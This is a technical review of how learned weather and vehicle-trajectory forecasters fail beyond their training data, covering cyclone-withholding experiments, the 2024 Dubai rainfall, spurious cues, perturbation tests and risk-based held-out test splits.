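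The researchers tested the models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours, which they counted as Category 5. They defined strength within ERA5 because it understates the strongest storms. The official scale uses wind speed and includes more storms. For each storm, they ran all five models from 51 slightly different starting states, first from a day before the storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold and then from a day after. Each starting time gave 5,100 forecasts per version of the data.

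The result is clearest for Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the models trained on the full data or after the random removal predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weaken at first and then slowly regain strength, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign in the output that the forecasts were wrong.

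The same happened across the 20 storms. The models trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day, but their forecast storms intensified much more slowly as the real storm approached 988 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken towards strengths within the training range. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

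A developer who looked only at standard benchmark scores would have had no reason to prefer the other models to these. Both groups had similar error and correlation scores over the whole globe and over the tropics, and similar accuracy on Category 1–2 storms. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare.

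### What the missing storms were needed for

The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had left in storms from outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from rising moist air and the heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and it can have very low pressure with fairly light winds. The training data therefore included the pressure values, but not together with the winds and moisture of a strong tropical cyclone. So comparing one variable with its range in the training data is a poor way to decide whether an event is out of distribution.

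Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical law. Above the layer of air near the surface, the pressure force in a cyclone nearly balances the forces from its rotation and the Earth's:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind around the centre, g gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5 cyclones satisfy the equation, but the forecasts didn't within about 200 km of the centre, and the models trained on the full data were no better than those trained without strong cyclones. The full models still forecast strong storms reasonably well, which suggests that they had learned what strong storms look like more than the physics that gives them that form. Violating the equation therefore doesn't explain why only the models trained without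 strong cyclones failed.

The way the strong storms were removed may exaggerate the failure. FourCastNet's training compares forecasts with the next two snapshots, so the researchers also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong one. The only tropical storms just above 988 hPa left in the data were those that did not cross the threshold in the next 12 hours. A model trained on them would correctly learn that storms of this strength stop growing. In the x² example, this is like flattening the curve just before the edge of the data, so that a straight continuation would be flat too. Before a real record storm, the training data would not be missing this quarter of the snapshots, so the model's forecasts might level off less abruptly. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from an inability to extrapolate.

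The models that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin did much better. They predicted intensification for every storm they were tested on in that basin, from both starting times. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong cyclones from that basin did about as well as those trained on the full data. They did worse on the rest, perhaps because they had fewer strong cyclones in their training data overall, as the Western Pacific accounts for about half of the removals. The researchers found the transfer surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned that strong cyclones occur only in certain places.

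### Stronger than anything seen, or seen elsewhere

The same group named these two ways of forecasting an event without local precedent. In extrapolation, a model learns from weaker events and forecasts a stronger one. In translocation, it learns from events of similar or greater strength in other places, if they develop similarly. FourCastNet translocated when it applied what it had learned in one ocean basin to another, but it failed to extrapolate when it was trained without any strong cyclones.

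A successful forecast of a local record can be mistaken for extrapolation. On 16 April 2024, the United Arab Emirates had unprecedented rain, with 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, ECMWF newsletter). In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined how three learned models, FuXi, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast the storm. They averaged the rain over a 100 by 100 km box around Dubai, which gives lower totals than a single rain gauge.

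| Rain around Dubai | Highest 12-hour total (mm) |
|---|---|
| Previous maximum in the training data | 33 |
| The 2024 storm in ERA5 | 60 |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 |
| AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 |

GraphCast and AIFS predicted far more rain around Dubai than their training data contained for that region. But the storm was an extratropical cyclone, and ERA5 contains many such cyclones with at least as much rain at similar latitudes in the Northern Hemisphere. The amount of moisture flowing north was new for the Dubai area. The wind and humidity were each high but within their local range, and only their combination was unprecedented there. The training data did contain that combination elsewhere between 20° and 50° north.

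This makes translocation possible but doesn't show that it happened. Sun and colleagues therefore calculated how much the rain forecast for Dubai responds to small changes in the input elsewhere. GraphCast's forecast responded to inputs across much of the globe, but most strongly to nearby ones. AIFS's forecast responded to inputs in a wide band around Dubai's latitude. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the models learned from distant storms. Wide sensitivity isn't necessary for translocation either, because a network that uses the same weights everywhere can apply what it learned in one region to another while using only nearby inputs.

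In a better test, the researchers trained GraphCast further on data with rainfall in other regions capped. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, close to the old local maximum, so training on other regions clearly affects the forecast there. But capping the rain also teaches the network that heavy rain doesn't occur, which isn't the same as never showing it heavy rain. Settling this would require training GraphCast from scratch without the similar storms, as the group had done with FourCastNet, but the researchers considered that too expensive.

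GraphCast showed no sign of extrapolation on the five storms of this type with the most rain in the test years 2020 to 2023. These storms peaked at about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, less than the 126 mm of one storm in GraphCast's training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. A model that underestimates storms within the range of its training data is unlikely to predict stronger ones correctly.

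Rarity is only part of the reason, because learned weather models also smooth out small-scale detail, especially at longer lead times. If a model puts a patch of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, the loss includes two errors, one where the rain was predicted and one where it fell. When the location is uncertain, predicting a weaker, wider patch lowers the expected loss. Rarity alone can't explain FuXi's low five-day forecast for Dubai. The storm was equally rare in the one-day forecast, which exceeded the local maximum, while the five-day forecast didn't. Sun and colleagues concede that smoothing may also have hidden some ability to extrapolate.

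### Generating a storm that the data excluded

A newer experiment seems to contradict the cyclone result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that generates hourly rain maps for southeast Texas. It normally receives the first six hours of a storm and a description of the storm the user wants, such as its duration and peak intensity. It then starts from random noise, which differs for each storm it generates, and removes the noise step by step until a complete rain sequence remains.

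The researchers ranked the recorded storms by how extreme their combination of duration and peak intensity was, and removed the 96 storm windows above a cutoff from training. One of them was Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. For each window, they gave the model the initial rain and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, and generated 32 storms. They defined "extreme" from the training data and didn't give the model the real storm's duration or intensity. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the generated storms were within a factor of 1.25 of the real one in both duration and peak intensity. If the real storm lasted 60 hours, a match had to last between 48 and 75 hours. The share of matches didn't fall systematically as the storms became more severe.

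For Hurricane Harvey, the model generated 64 continuations from a single hour of rain around landfall. Over one group of Houston watersheds, the median rainfall in the next 24 hours was 268 mm, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The actual amount was within the range of the continuations, but a tenth of them exceeded about 460 mm.

StormGen can therefore produce storms beyond the boundary of its training data. But it had a simpler task than FourCastNet. The probability of a future y after a past x can be split by the type of storm c that develops:

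$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,c).$$

A forecaster has to estimate both factors, including p(c | x), the probability that this particular storm will become extreme. StormGen did not have to estimate that probability, because its input specified that the storm would become extreme. FourCastNet, trained without strong cyclones, failed at this step because it assigned almost no probability to the outcome that occurred.

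The exclusion test also had no penalty for false alarms, because it covered only storms that had become extreme. Suppose one in a hundred storms with a similar beginning becomes extreme. A generator that always produces extreme storms could match that one well and be badly wrong about the other 99. This is fine for StormGen's purpose, which is to give engineers a range of plausible storms for testing flood defences, but such a generator would be no use for deciding when to evacuate a city.

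The excluded storms may have been easier to extrapolate to for two other reasons. The boundary depends on duration and intensity together, so some of these storms may have combined a duration and an intensity that each appeared separately in the training data. StormGen's network also works with the square root of the rain rate, which the program squares at the end. For y = x², a network that predicted the square root would only have to learn a straight line, and it would get the right answer at x = 2. Xu and colleagues found that building the right nonlinearity into the inputs or the architecture helps a network extrapolate. Tsao and colleagues didn't test whether the square root helped with their storms.

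The preprint also has inconsistencies that call for caution. In a separate test of flood scenarios, coverage rose from 60% to 76% according to the introduction, but from 72.4% to 96.6% according to the results section, which also describes the added scenarios as stand-ins for StormGen's output. A comparison with another rainfall model uses constructed examples. The preprint doesn't describe the exclusion test as using stand-ins or constructed examples, but nobody else appears to have reproduced that test yet.

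A model can generate an extreme storm without particular skill at forecasting one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, and searched for small changes to the starting weather that would turn it into something like Hurricane Sandy. The weather model they used lets a program calculate how each change to the starting weather affects the result, so they could search step by step. They found a storm that turned west like Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. It is less certain that the real atmosphere would produce this storm, because the model doesn't resolve the core of a hurricane. Researchers may still be able to use synthetic storms like this as training data.

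### Would a newer model do better?

Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, which they chose because it was publicly available for training and needed much less computation to train than newer models. Even so, training each of the 25 FourCastNet models took about a week on four high-end graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days. They expect other models to fail in the same way, since nearly all are trained on the same kind of data to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

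FourCastNet might be worse than average. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes a test on an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, that brought extreme rain to California in 2017. The researchers altered the starting conditions to represent a future climate and used a physics-based simulation as the reference. Two networks from FourCastNet's family lost almost all of the effect of the change within 24 hours. In a milder version of the test, the learned models in general responded more weakly than the physics-based simulation.

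GraphCast, by contrast, is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on a mesh. Xu and colleagues found that such networks can extrapolate well on some problems, including the motion of bodies under gravity, but this depended on designers building the problem's nonlinear steps into the network or its inputs. GraphCast learns from data how storms intensify, so being a graph network doesn't by itself ensure that it predicts intensification correctly beyond the training data. Newer models that generate their forecasts from noise, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, smooth the weather less, which should help with the strongest events in the training data but doesn't give them examples of stronger ones.

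No team appears to have repeated the full experiment by training a newer model from scratch without strong cyclones. The closest test is the extra training of GraphCast with capped rainfall. Its result is consistent with the cyclone study, but it covers only rainfall in one storm and started from a network already trained on the heavy rain.

Results could also differ for other types of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a model can learn some of them from weaker examples, and the theory of ReLU networks suggests that this is more likely where an event's strength grows roughly linearly with its causes. Scores on real record-breaking weather aren't enough to settle the question, because a record for one place may be well within the range of the global training data, as it was in Dubai. A model can therefore forecast many such records without being able to extrapolate. Recent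 papers also disagree about what these scores show. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats poor performance on unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation, while *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes that learned models generally fail on them.

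## Reliance on irrelevant cues, and perturbation tests that reveal it

A forecaster can also fail on a scene with nothing extreme in it, because it has learned to use a cue that usually accompanies a behaviour but doesn't cause it. Researchers call such cues spurious. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two cars that move alike until one turns left at a junction. A forecaster that relied on the similarity would predict that the turning car would keep following the other, and an automated car acting on that forecast could hit it.

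### Parked cars on slow streets

Suppose that cars on narrow streets travel 10 m less over the next three seconds than cars on wide streets. In the training data, parked cars line every narrow street and no wide one, but drivers slow down only because of the width. Let m be 1 if the map shows a narrow street and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be 1 if there are parked cars. A simple forecaster starts from the distance for a wide street and subtracts

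$$a\,m+b\,s.$$

In every training case m = s, so the forecast depends only on a + b, and any two weights that add up to 10 fit the data perfectly.

| Metres subtracted | Narrow street, parked cars | Narrow street, no parked cars | Wide street, parked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| a = 10, b = 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| a = 5, b = 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| a = 0, b = 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

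All three forecasters have the same training loss and the same score on a random test split, where parked cars line the same kinds of street as in training. The difference between them appears only when this pattern changes, for example when a council clears the parked cars from a narrow street for resurfacing. The last forecaster then predicts that every car will be 10 m further ahead than it really is.

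The loss does not favour the correct weights. If training minimises the squared error in small steps from a = b = 0, both weights always change by the same amount and end at 5. If s instead counts the parked cars, of which there are always three, b grows three times as fast as a, and training ends at a = 1 and b = 3. The parked cars then account for 9 of the 10 metres. Each cue's share depends on how the input represents it, not on whether it is the cause.

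Narrow streets usually have parked cars, but not always. Training examples without them shift the model's weights towards using the street width recorded on the map, but only weakly, because such examples are rare. The problem is different if the map doesn't record width, because parked cars are then the best available evidence of a slow street, and even an ideal forecaster should use them. Its forecasts would still be wrong in a town that bans parking on narrow streets.

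### How the test works

A perturbation test breaks the accompaniment on purpose:

1. Choose a change to the input that should leave the future unaltered, such as removing parked cars that nobody has to steer around.
2. Apply it to recorded scenes, and keep the recorded future as the correct answer.
3. Run the same trained model on the original and the changed scenes.
4. Measure how much the forecasts differ.

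For the last step, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, use the average absolute change in error. If xᵢ is the original scene and x̃ᵢ the changed one, it is

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{minADE}(\tilde{x}_i)-\text{minADE}(x_i)\,\big|.$$

The absolute value matters because a change can also improve a forecast by luck. If the error rises from 1 to 1.5 m in one scene and falls from 1 to 0.5 m in another, the average error stays at 1 m, but Abs(Δ) is 0.5 m.

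This measure can miss a large change in the predicted paths, since minADE depends only on the best path and the other five could change completely. The researchers therefore also divided the ground into half-metre squares and calculated what share of the squares crossed by either set of paths were crossed by both. This second measure can be calculated without the true future, but it doesn't account for the paths' speeds or weights.

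### Deleting road users who don't matter

To find out which road users could be deleted, Roelofs and colleagues had five people watch each 20-second scene in WOMD's validation set. The annotators marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the automated car's place, including any they were unsure about. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one annotator had marked it. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant.

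The researchers then deleted one of four groups of road users: all the irrelevant ones, a random selection of the irrelevant ones equal in number to the relevant ones, all the stationary ones, or all the relevant ones. They tested three forecasters, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, on predicting the automated car's own path. They also tested versions of two of these forecasters trained to predict the paths of all road users. Values are in metres.

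| Model | minADE, full scene | minADE, all irrelevant deleted | Abs(Δ), all irrelevant deleted | Abs(Δ), equal number deleted | Abs(Δ), relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| MultiPath++, all road users | 0.900 | 0.945 | 0.226 | 0.103 | 0.231 |
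| SceneTransformer, all road users | 0.305 | 0.328 | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| SceneTransformer, all road users jointly | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.170 | 0.051 | 0.207 |

Deleting all irrelevant agents changed the error by an average of 25% to 38% of its original value, counting both increases and decreases. The average error rose by only 2% to 8%, and with MultiPath++ the error fell in 43% of scenes. The error changed by less than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by more than 1 m, and up to 8 m, in a few.

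The models did distinguish relevant road users from irrelevant ones to some extent. Deleting relevant road users had almost three times the effect of deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The total effect of the irrelevant ones was almost as large as that of the relevant ones only because there were many more of them.

Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that the models overfit to accidental features of the training scenes, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. In support of this, versions of a model that had trained for too long were more sensitive to the deletions, and more training data reduced the sensitivity. Abs(Δ) was 37% of MultiPath++'s error when the model was trained on a tenth of the data, and 25% when it was trained on all of it. Another explanation is that the models infer where the road is from the other cars instead of the map. After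 one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road, although the map was still in its input.

Newer forecasters may do better. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletions with MTR and EDA, both trained on a fifth of WOMD. Removing the irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for MTR and 17.0% for EDA, while removing the relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. This gap is much wider than in the 2022 study, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because their training differed.

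Jost and colleagues also estimated the effect of each road user on the forecast. They added road users to a scene in random order, recorded how each addition changed the forecast's score, and averaged the changes over many orders to get each road user's Shapley value. They then compared forecasts that used everyone, nobody, or only the road users with a helpful effect. For QEANet on nuScenes, the minADE over ten paths was 1.05 m with everyone, 1.12 m with nobody and 0.96 m with only the helpful ones, so the remaining road users cancelled more than half of the benefit.

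That comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the researchers used the true future to choose the helpful road users. Even if all the effects were random, choosing the helpful road users afterwards would lower the error. On WOMD the problem almost disappears. MTR's error was 0.700 m with all road users and 0.695 m with only the helpful ones, but 0.893 m with none.

They trained QEANet five times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the five models agreed little more than chance would predict on which road users helped. We would expect this if the data, as with the parked cars, do not determine which cue a model should use. However, the agreement measure counts only whether an effect is positive or negative, so road users with almost no effect also lower the measured agreement.

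### Causes, styles and accidental cues

A cue can be relevant even if its relation to behaviour varies from place to place. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) divides the hidden influences on movement into three groups. Invariant causes, such as inertia, work the same way everywhere. Styles, such as driving on the left or keeping a certain distance from others, differ between places but still affect behaviour. Spurious features, such as the amount of sensor noise, are correlated with behaviour but don't affect it. Noise can help predict movement because crowds both add noise, by blocking the sensor's view, and make people walk in curves.

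To test the effect of a spurious feature, the researchers added an artificial noise reading to the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings. Its value at each moment was

$$\sigma=\alpha(\gamma+1),$$

where γ measures how much the pedestrian's velocity changes over the next 3.2 seconds and α is a constant for each place. The reading therefore partly gave away the future. They trained a forecaster at four places, with α set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested it at a fifth with values up to 64.

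The forecaster did well within the training range, but at α = 64 its average error was about 3 m, roughly three times as high as within that range. The pedestrians' recorded positions and true futures were the same at every α, so the added reading alone caused the increase. In one example, the predicted path became much shorter as α rose, as if the pedestrian had abruptly slowed down. This is strong evidence that a forecaster trained in the ordinary way will use such a cue, but the researchers made the cue unusually informative, and real sensor noise would probably be less so.

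Liu and colleagues then trained the forecaster with a penalty for relations that differ between places. If Rₑ is the average loss at place e, and g is the part of the network that turns its internal representation into a forecast, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Big[R_e+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R_e\rVert^2\Big].$$

The gradient ∇Rₑ is zero when no small change to g would reduce the error at that place. Suppose parked cars are associated with a 10 m reduction in one town and a 2 m reduction in another. Training on the pooled data gives a value in between. Moving it towards either town's own value would reduce the error in that town, so the penalty is large. The penalty is small only if the network uses features that relate to movement in the same way in both towns. With this penalty, the forecasts barely changed as α rose.

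The penalty didn't help with style. In simulations where pedestrians kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 m apart, the error on the training styles was 0.113 m with ordinary training and 0.115 m with the penalty. When the minimum distance was 0.6 m, which was not in the training data, both errors rose to about 0.19 m. The penalty tends to remove style along with the spurious features, since both vary between places. Adding a second network that estimated the style from a longer recording of the same place reduced the error at the new distance to 0.107 m.

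### Bending the road

A forecaster can also rely too little on a relevant cue. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, tested this by bending the road in recorded scenes from Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. Bending the road changes the correct path, so the researchers judged a forecast by whether it stayed on the road, not by comparing errors.

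They placed each scene so that the car drives along the x axis, and moved every point of the map sideways:

$$(s_x,\;s_y)\;\to\;\big(s_x,\;s_y+f(s_x-5)\big),$$

with f equal to zero for negative values. The road behind the car and for the first 5 m ahead stays as it was. They used a single bend, two opposite bends and a wavy road. One of the wavy roads has

$$f(s)=6\,\big(1-\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.017\,s)\big),$$

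which moves the road 12 m to the side at about 34 m ahead.

A car can take a bend of radius R only up to a speed of √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient, which the researchers set to 0.7, and g is gravitational acceleration. The tightest part of this wavy road has a radius of about 15 m, so the limit is about 10 m/s. If the recorded car exceeded this limit, they slowed down its past movement. For each scene and model, they then searched for the bend that put the most predicted points off the road.

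| Model | Off-road forecasts, original scenes | Off-road forecasts, worst bend found |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based driver following the lane centre | 0% | 0% |

The three learned forecasters almost never predicted paths that left the road in the original scenes. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models rarely needed the map because a car's past movement usually shows where it will go. Past movement doesn't reveal a bend that begins just ahead of the car. Their hypothesis fits an example in which LaneGCN continued the car's past motion straight off the bend.

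These are worst-case figures, and an average over many bends is a fairer guide to ordinary performance. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) reports such averages on Argoverse 2. Wayformer's off-road measure rose from 0.68 to 4.16, and that of a smaller model, Autobots, rose from 0.30 to 1.19. In a test on 100 Argoverse 2 scenes, *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that 66% of the paths from a forecaster called HPTR left the road, compared with 1% for a new model guided by the road boundaries. *Path Diffuser* (2025) reports the same contrast for a learned traffic simulator, whose vehicles often drove straight on when it didn't have candidate paths that followed the lanes. Using the road layout to shape the predicted path makes this error much less common, but a path that stays on the road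 can still have the wrong speed or take the wrong turning.

### Random noise in a hurricane's starting state

Adding random noise to recorded positions is easier than adding a new road, but it tests how forecasters respond to inaccurate positions rather than to a different road layout. When Jost and colleagues added such noise in nuScenes, the error of two forecasters changed by only about 1% to 2%.

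In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) did the same with a weather model, a successor to the FourCastNet used in the cyclone experiment. They started from the ERA5 state of 13 September 2018 and added independent, zero-mean random noise to all 73 variables at every grid point. The noise's standard deviation ranged from 2% to 50% of each variable's standard deviation, and they ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours at each noise level. Because the noise represents measurement error, the correct forecast is still the real storm.

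With up to 10% noise, the predicted track stayed about as accurate as without noise. At 20% and above, it drifted further from the real track, but even at 50% it went in roughly the right direction. The model predicted too weak a storm at every noise level, including zero, so the noise can't have caused that error.

The track forecast therefore doesn't depend on exact values at single grid points. Independent errors largely cancel when averaged over an area (over a block of ten by ten points, they shrink to a tenth), so the large-scale winds that steer a hurricane survive. Large-scale spurious cues survive too, so a model could pass this test while relying heavily on them.

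When noise shifted the mean of the input variables, the model's forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. The smallest shift was 2% of a variable's mean, which is a large error for sea-level pressure, about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth. Lizerbram and colleagues suggest that the shifted values no longer matched the means the model uses to standardise its input.

The study also started the model from purely random numbers. Within 84 hours, most variables had turned into smooth, plausible weather maps, although surface pressure stayed mostly random and some humidity values remained below zero. So a realistic-looking forecast is not evidence that the model received sensible input. The study covers only one model and one storm, and does not include a physics-based model for comparison.

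### Could the edited scenes be real?

The main objection to perturbation tests is that an edited scene may never occur on real roads, so a failure there is weak evidence of how a model would perform on them. Navarro and colleagues, whose BackgroundAgents benchmark reuses the CausalAgents labels, raise this objection to simulated attacks by other road users, where implausible movements may cause the rise in error. Deleting road users can cause similar problems. Roelofs and colleagues acknowledge that scenes with so few road users may be rare in the training data, in which case the test would partly measure how the model handles unusually empty scenes.

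The equal-number deletions partly answer this objection, because they leave most of the scene in place and the error still changed by 8% to 16%. Deleting every irrelevant agent changed the error far more. The smaller change could be because fewer misleading cues are gone or because the scene looks more normal, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

A road user can also be informative without influencing anyone. If the state of a traffic light is missing from the data, cars moving off in the next lane show that it has turned green. Deleting those cars wouldn't change what the automated car did, but it would make even an ideal forecast less certain. The annotators also marked only the car directly ahead in a queue, although the first car to brake may give the earliest warning. The ideal Abs(Δ) is therefore above zero, but nobody knows by how much.

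Bahari and colleagues can better defend their test on bent roads. The rule-based driver stayed on every road, so the roads were drivable at the given speeds. Milder bends also caused failures. On a scale where the full test has strength 9, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes at strength 1 and in 35% at strength 3. The failures were not specific to one model, since WIMP also failed in 61% of the scenes where LaneGCN failed.

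The researchers also looked for real roads like the ones they had made. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, and retrieved the ten most similar to each bent road. LaneGCN predicted off-road paths at some of these places too. The researchers report individual examples but no failure rate, so the search shows that such roads exist but not how often a car would meet one.

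## Building a test set by holding out one end of a dataset

To test a forecaster on unusual scenes without editing any, researchers can rank recorded scenes by some property, train the model on all but one end of the ranking, and test it on that end. One group ranked scenes by air pressure to hold strong cyclones out of FourCastNet's training data. The held-out cases really happened, so a failure on them cannot be an artefact of editing.

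In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro and colleagues describe such tests with two functions. A characterisation function c gives each scene s a value c(s), such as the number of pedestrians in it. A splitting function f uses these values to send each scene to one of two sets:

$$f(c(s))\in\{\text{seen},\ \text{unseen}\}.$$

The model trains on most of the seen scenes. The rest, chosen at random, form the validation set, which gives the in-distribution error. The unseen scenes form the test set. Researchers can change one function and keep the other, for example to withhold the emptiest scenes instead of the most crowded ones. All the scenes have the same sensors and map format, so these can't explain a higher error on the test set.

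### Ten scenes, two test sets

The ten scenes below are invented, and each stands for several thousand similar ones. Bystanders are road users who don't affect what the automated car does.

| Scene | Bystanders | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Empty straight road | 2 | 1 |
| B. Queue at a red light | 30 | 2 |
| C. Following a bus | 12 | 4 |
| D. Quiet roundabout | 8 | 5 |
| E. Driving past a street market | 85 | 3 |
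| F. Lane change on a fast road | 15 | 7 |
| G. Left turn across oncoming traffic | 20 | 9 |
| H. Cyclist passing a stopped van | 25 | 8 |
| I. Crowd behind barriers at a stadium | 140 | 2 |
| J. Hard braking for a pedestrian | 10 | 10 |

Suppose f puts the 20% of scenes with the highest c in the test set. If c counts bystanders, the test set consists of the market (E) and the stadium (I). If c is the risk score, the test set consists of the left turn (G) and the hard braking (J). The stadium scene is therefore out of distribution under the first split but an ordinary training example under the second.

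Take the split by risk. The model trains on seven of the remaining eight scenes, and the quiet roundabout serves for validation. If the model's error is 2.0 m on the roundabout and averages 3.2 m on G and J, the OOD gap is

$$\frac{3.2-2.0}{2.0}=60\%.$$

The model had never trained on scenes like G and J, but those scenes may also be harder to forecast than a quiet roundabout.

### Scoring a scene for risk

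Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) built the forerunner of these benchmarks, *SafeShift*, by ranking about 170,000 WOMD scenes by risk. They first calculated features of each road user's movement, such as speed, acceleration, waiting time, and how far the path was from common patterns. They then calculated features for each pair of road users, including the time until the two would collide, how hard a driver would have to brake to avoid that, and whether their paths actually overlapped.

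They inverted features such as time to collision, so that a larger number always means more risk, took the highest value of each feature during the scene, and combined these values in a weighted sum. The score of road user i is its individual score plus its score with everyone else:

$$\text{Score}_i=\text{Ind}_i+\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Soc}_{ij}.$$

A scene's score is a weighted sum of its road users' scores, divided by the number of road users. Road users near the ones the model has to predict get more weight. The feature weights come from an earlier scoring scheme, so a high score means that a scene is risky by that scheme's standards, not that crashes are more common in such scenes.

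A score based only on what happened misses danger that a driver avoided early. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a crossing 20 m ahead, and a pedestrian will be on the crossing in two seconds. The driver brakes gently and stops 8 m short. The recording shows a calm stop, but a distracted driver would have reached the crossing at the same time as the pedestrian.

To find such scenes, Stoler and colleagues gave each road user a counterfactual path, in which it keeps its speed and follows its lane. They scored this path against the recorded paths of the other road users, then kept the higher of this score and the score for the road user's own recorded path.

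*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turned the scoring into a toolkit that works on several datasets. Its counterfactual test keeps one road user at a time at constant velocity and finds the change that most increases the risk between the automated car and another road user. In 34% of 5,000 WOMD scenes, the largest increase came from the automated car failing to react, and in a further 36% to 40% it came from another road user failing to react. In the remaining scenes, no change raised the score enough to count. Much ordinary driving is evidently safe only because people react to each other, although some of these cases may be artefacts, since a car at constant velocity drives straight off any bend.

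### More collisions at the same accuracy

Stoler and colleagues held out the 20% of scenes with the highest scores, about 35,000, and compared this with a random split and with an existing method that groups scenes by features such as lane shape. They trained MTR, then the leading forecaster on WOMD, and a weaker model, A-VRNN. The collision rate is the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of other road users. Each cell gives the result on the validation scenes, then on the test scenes.

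| Split | Paths | minFDE (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | MTR | 1.58 / 1.59 | 0.062 / 0.061 |
| Random | A-VRNN | 4.63 / 4.67 | 0.057 / 0.058 |
| Random | Recorded | – | 0.008 / 0.009 |
| Lane-shape groups | MTR | 1.50 / 1.55 | 0.060 / 0.051 |
| Lane-shape groups | A-VRNN | 4.59 / 4.70 | 0.062 / 0.049 |
| Lane-shape groups | Recorded | – | 0.009 / 0.007 |
| Risk | MTR | 1.59 / 1.59 | 0.044 / 0.100 |
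| Risk | A-VRNN | 5.26 / 5.55 | 0.042 / 0.099 |
| Risk | Recorded | – | 0.005 / 0.017 |

On the risk split, MTR's final displacement error (minFDE) was the same on both sets of scenes, but its predicted paths collided with other road users more than twice as often in the risky scenes, a problem that a developer checking only minFDE would have missed.

The rows for recorded paths show how often the true paths themselves "collide". The group's published code, cmubig's *SafeShift*, calculates this rate by using the true futures in place of the predictions. Few of these collisions can be real crashes, because WOMD contains almost none. The rest probably come from people passing very close to each other and from small errors in the recorded positions. The rate more than tripled on the risk split.

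Vehicles are therefore closer together in the risky scenes, and a 1.6 m error that is harmless on an empty road can put a predicted path through another car at a busy junction. So MTR's collision rate could double even if unfamiliarity did not make its predictions less accurate. Some of the increase also comes from the test itself, because the risk score counts overlapping paths.

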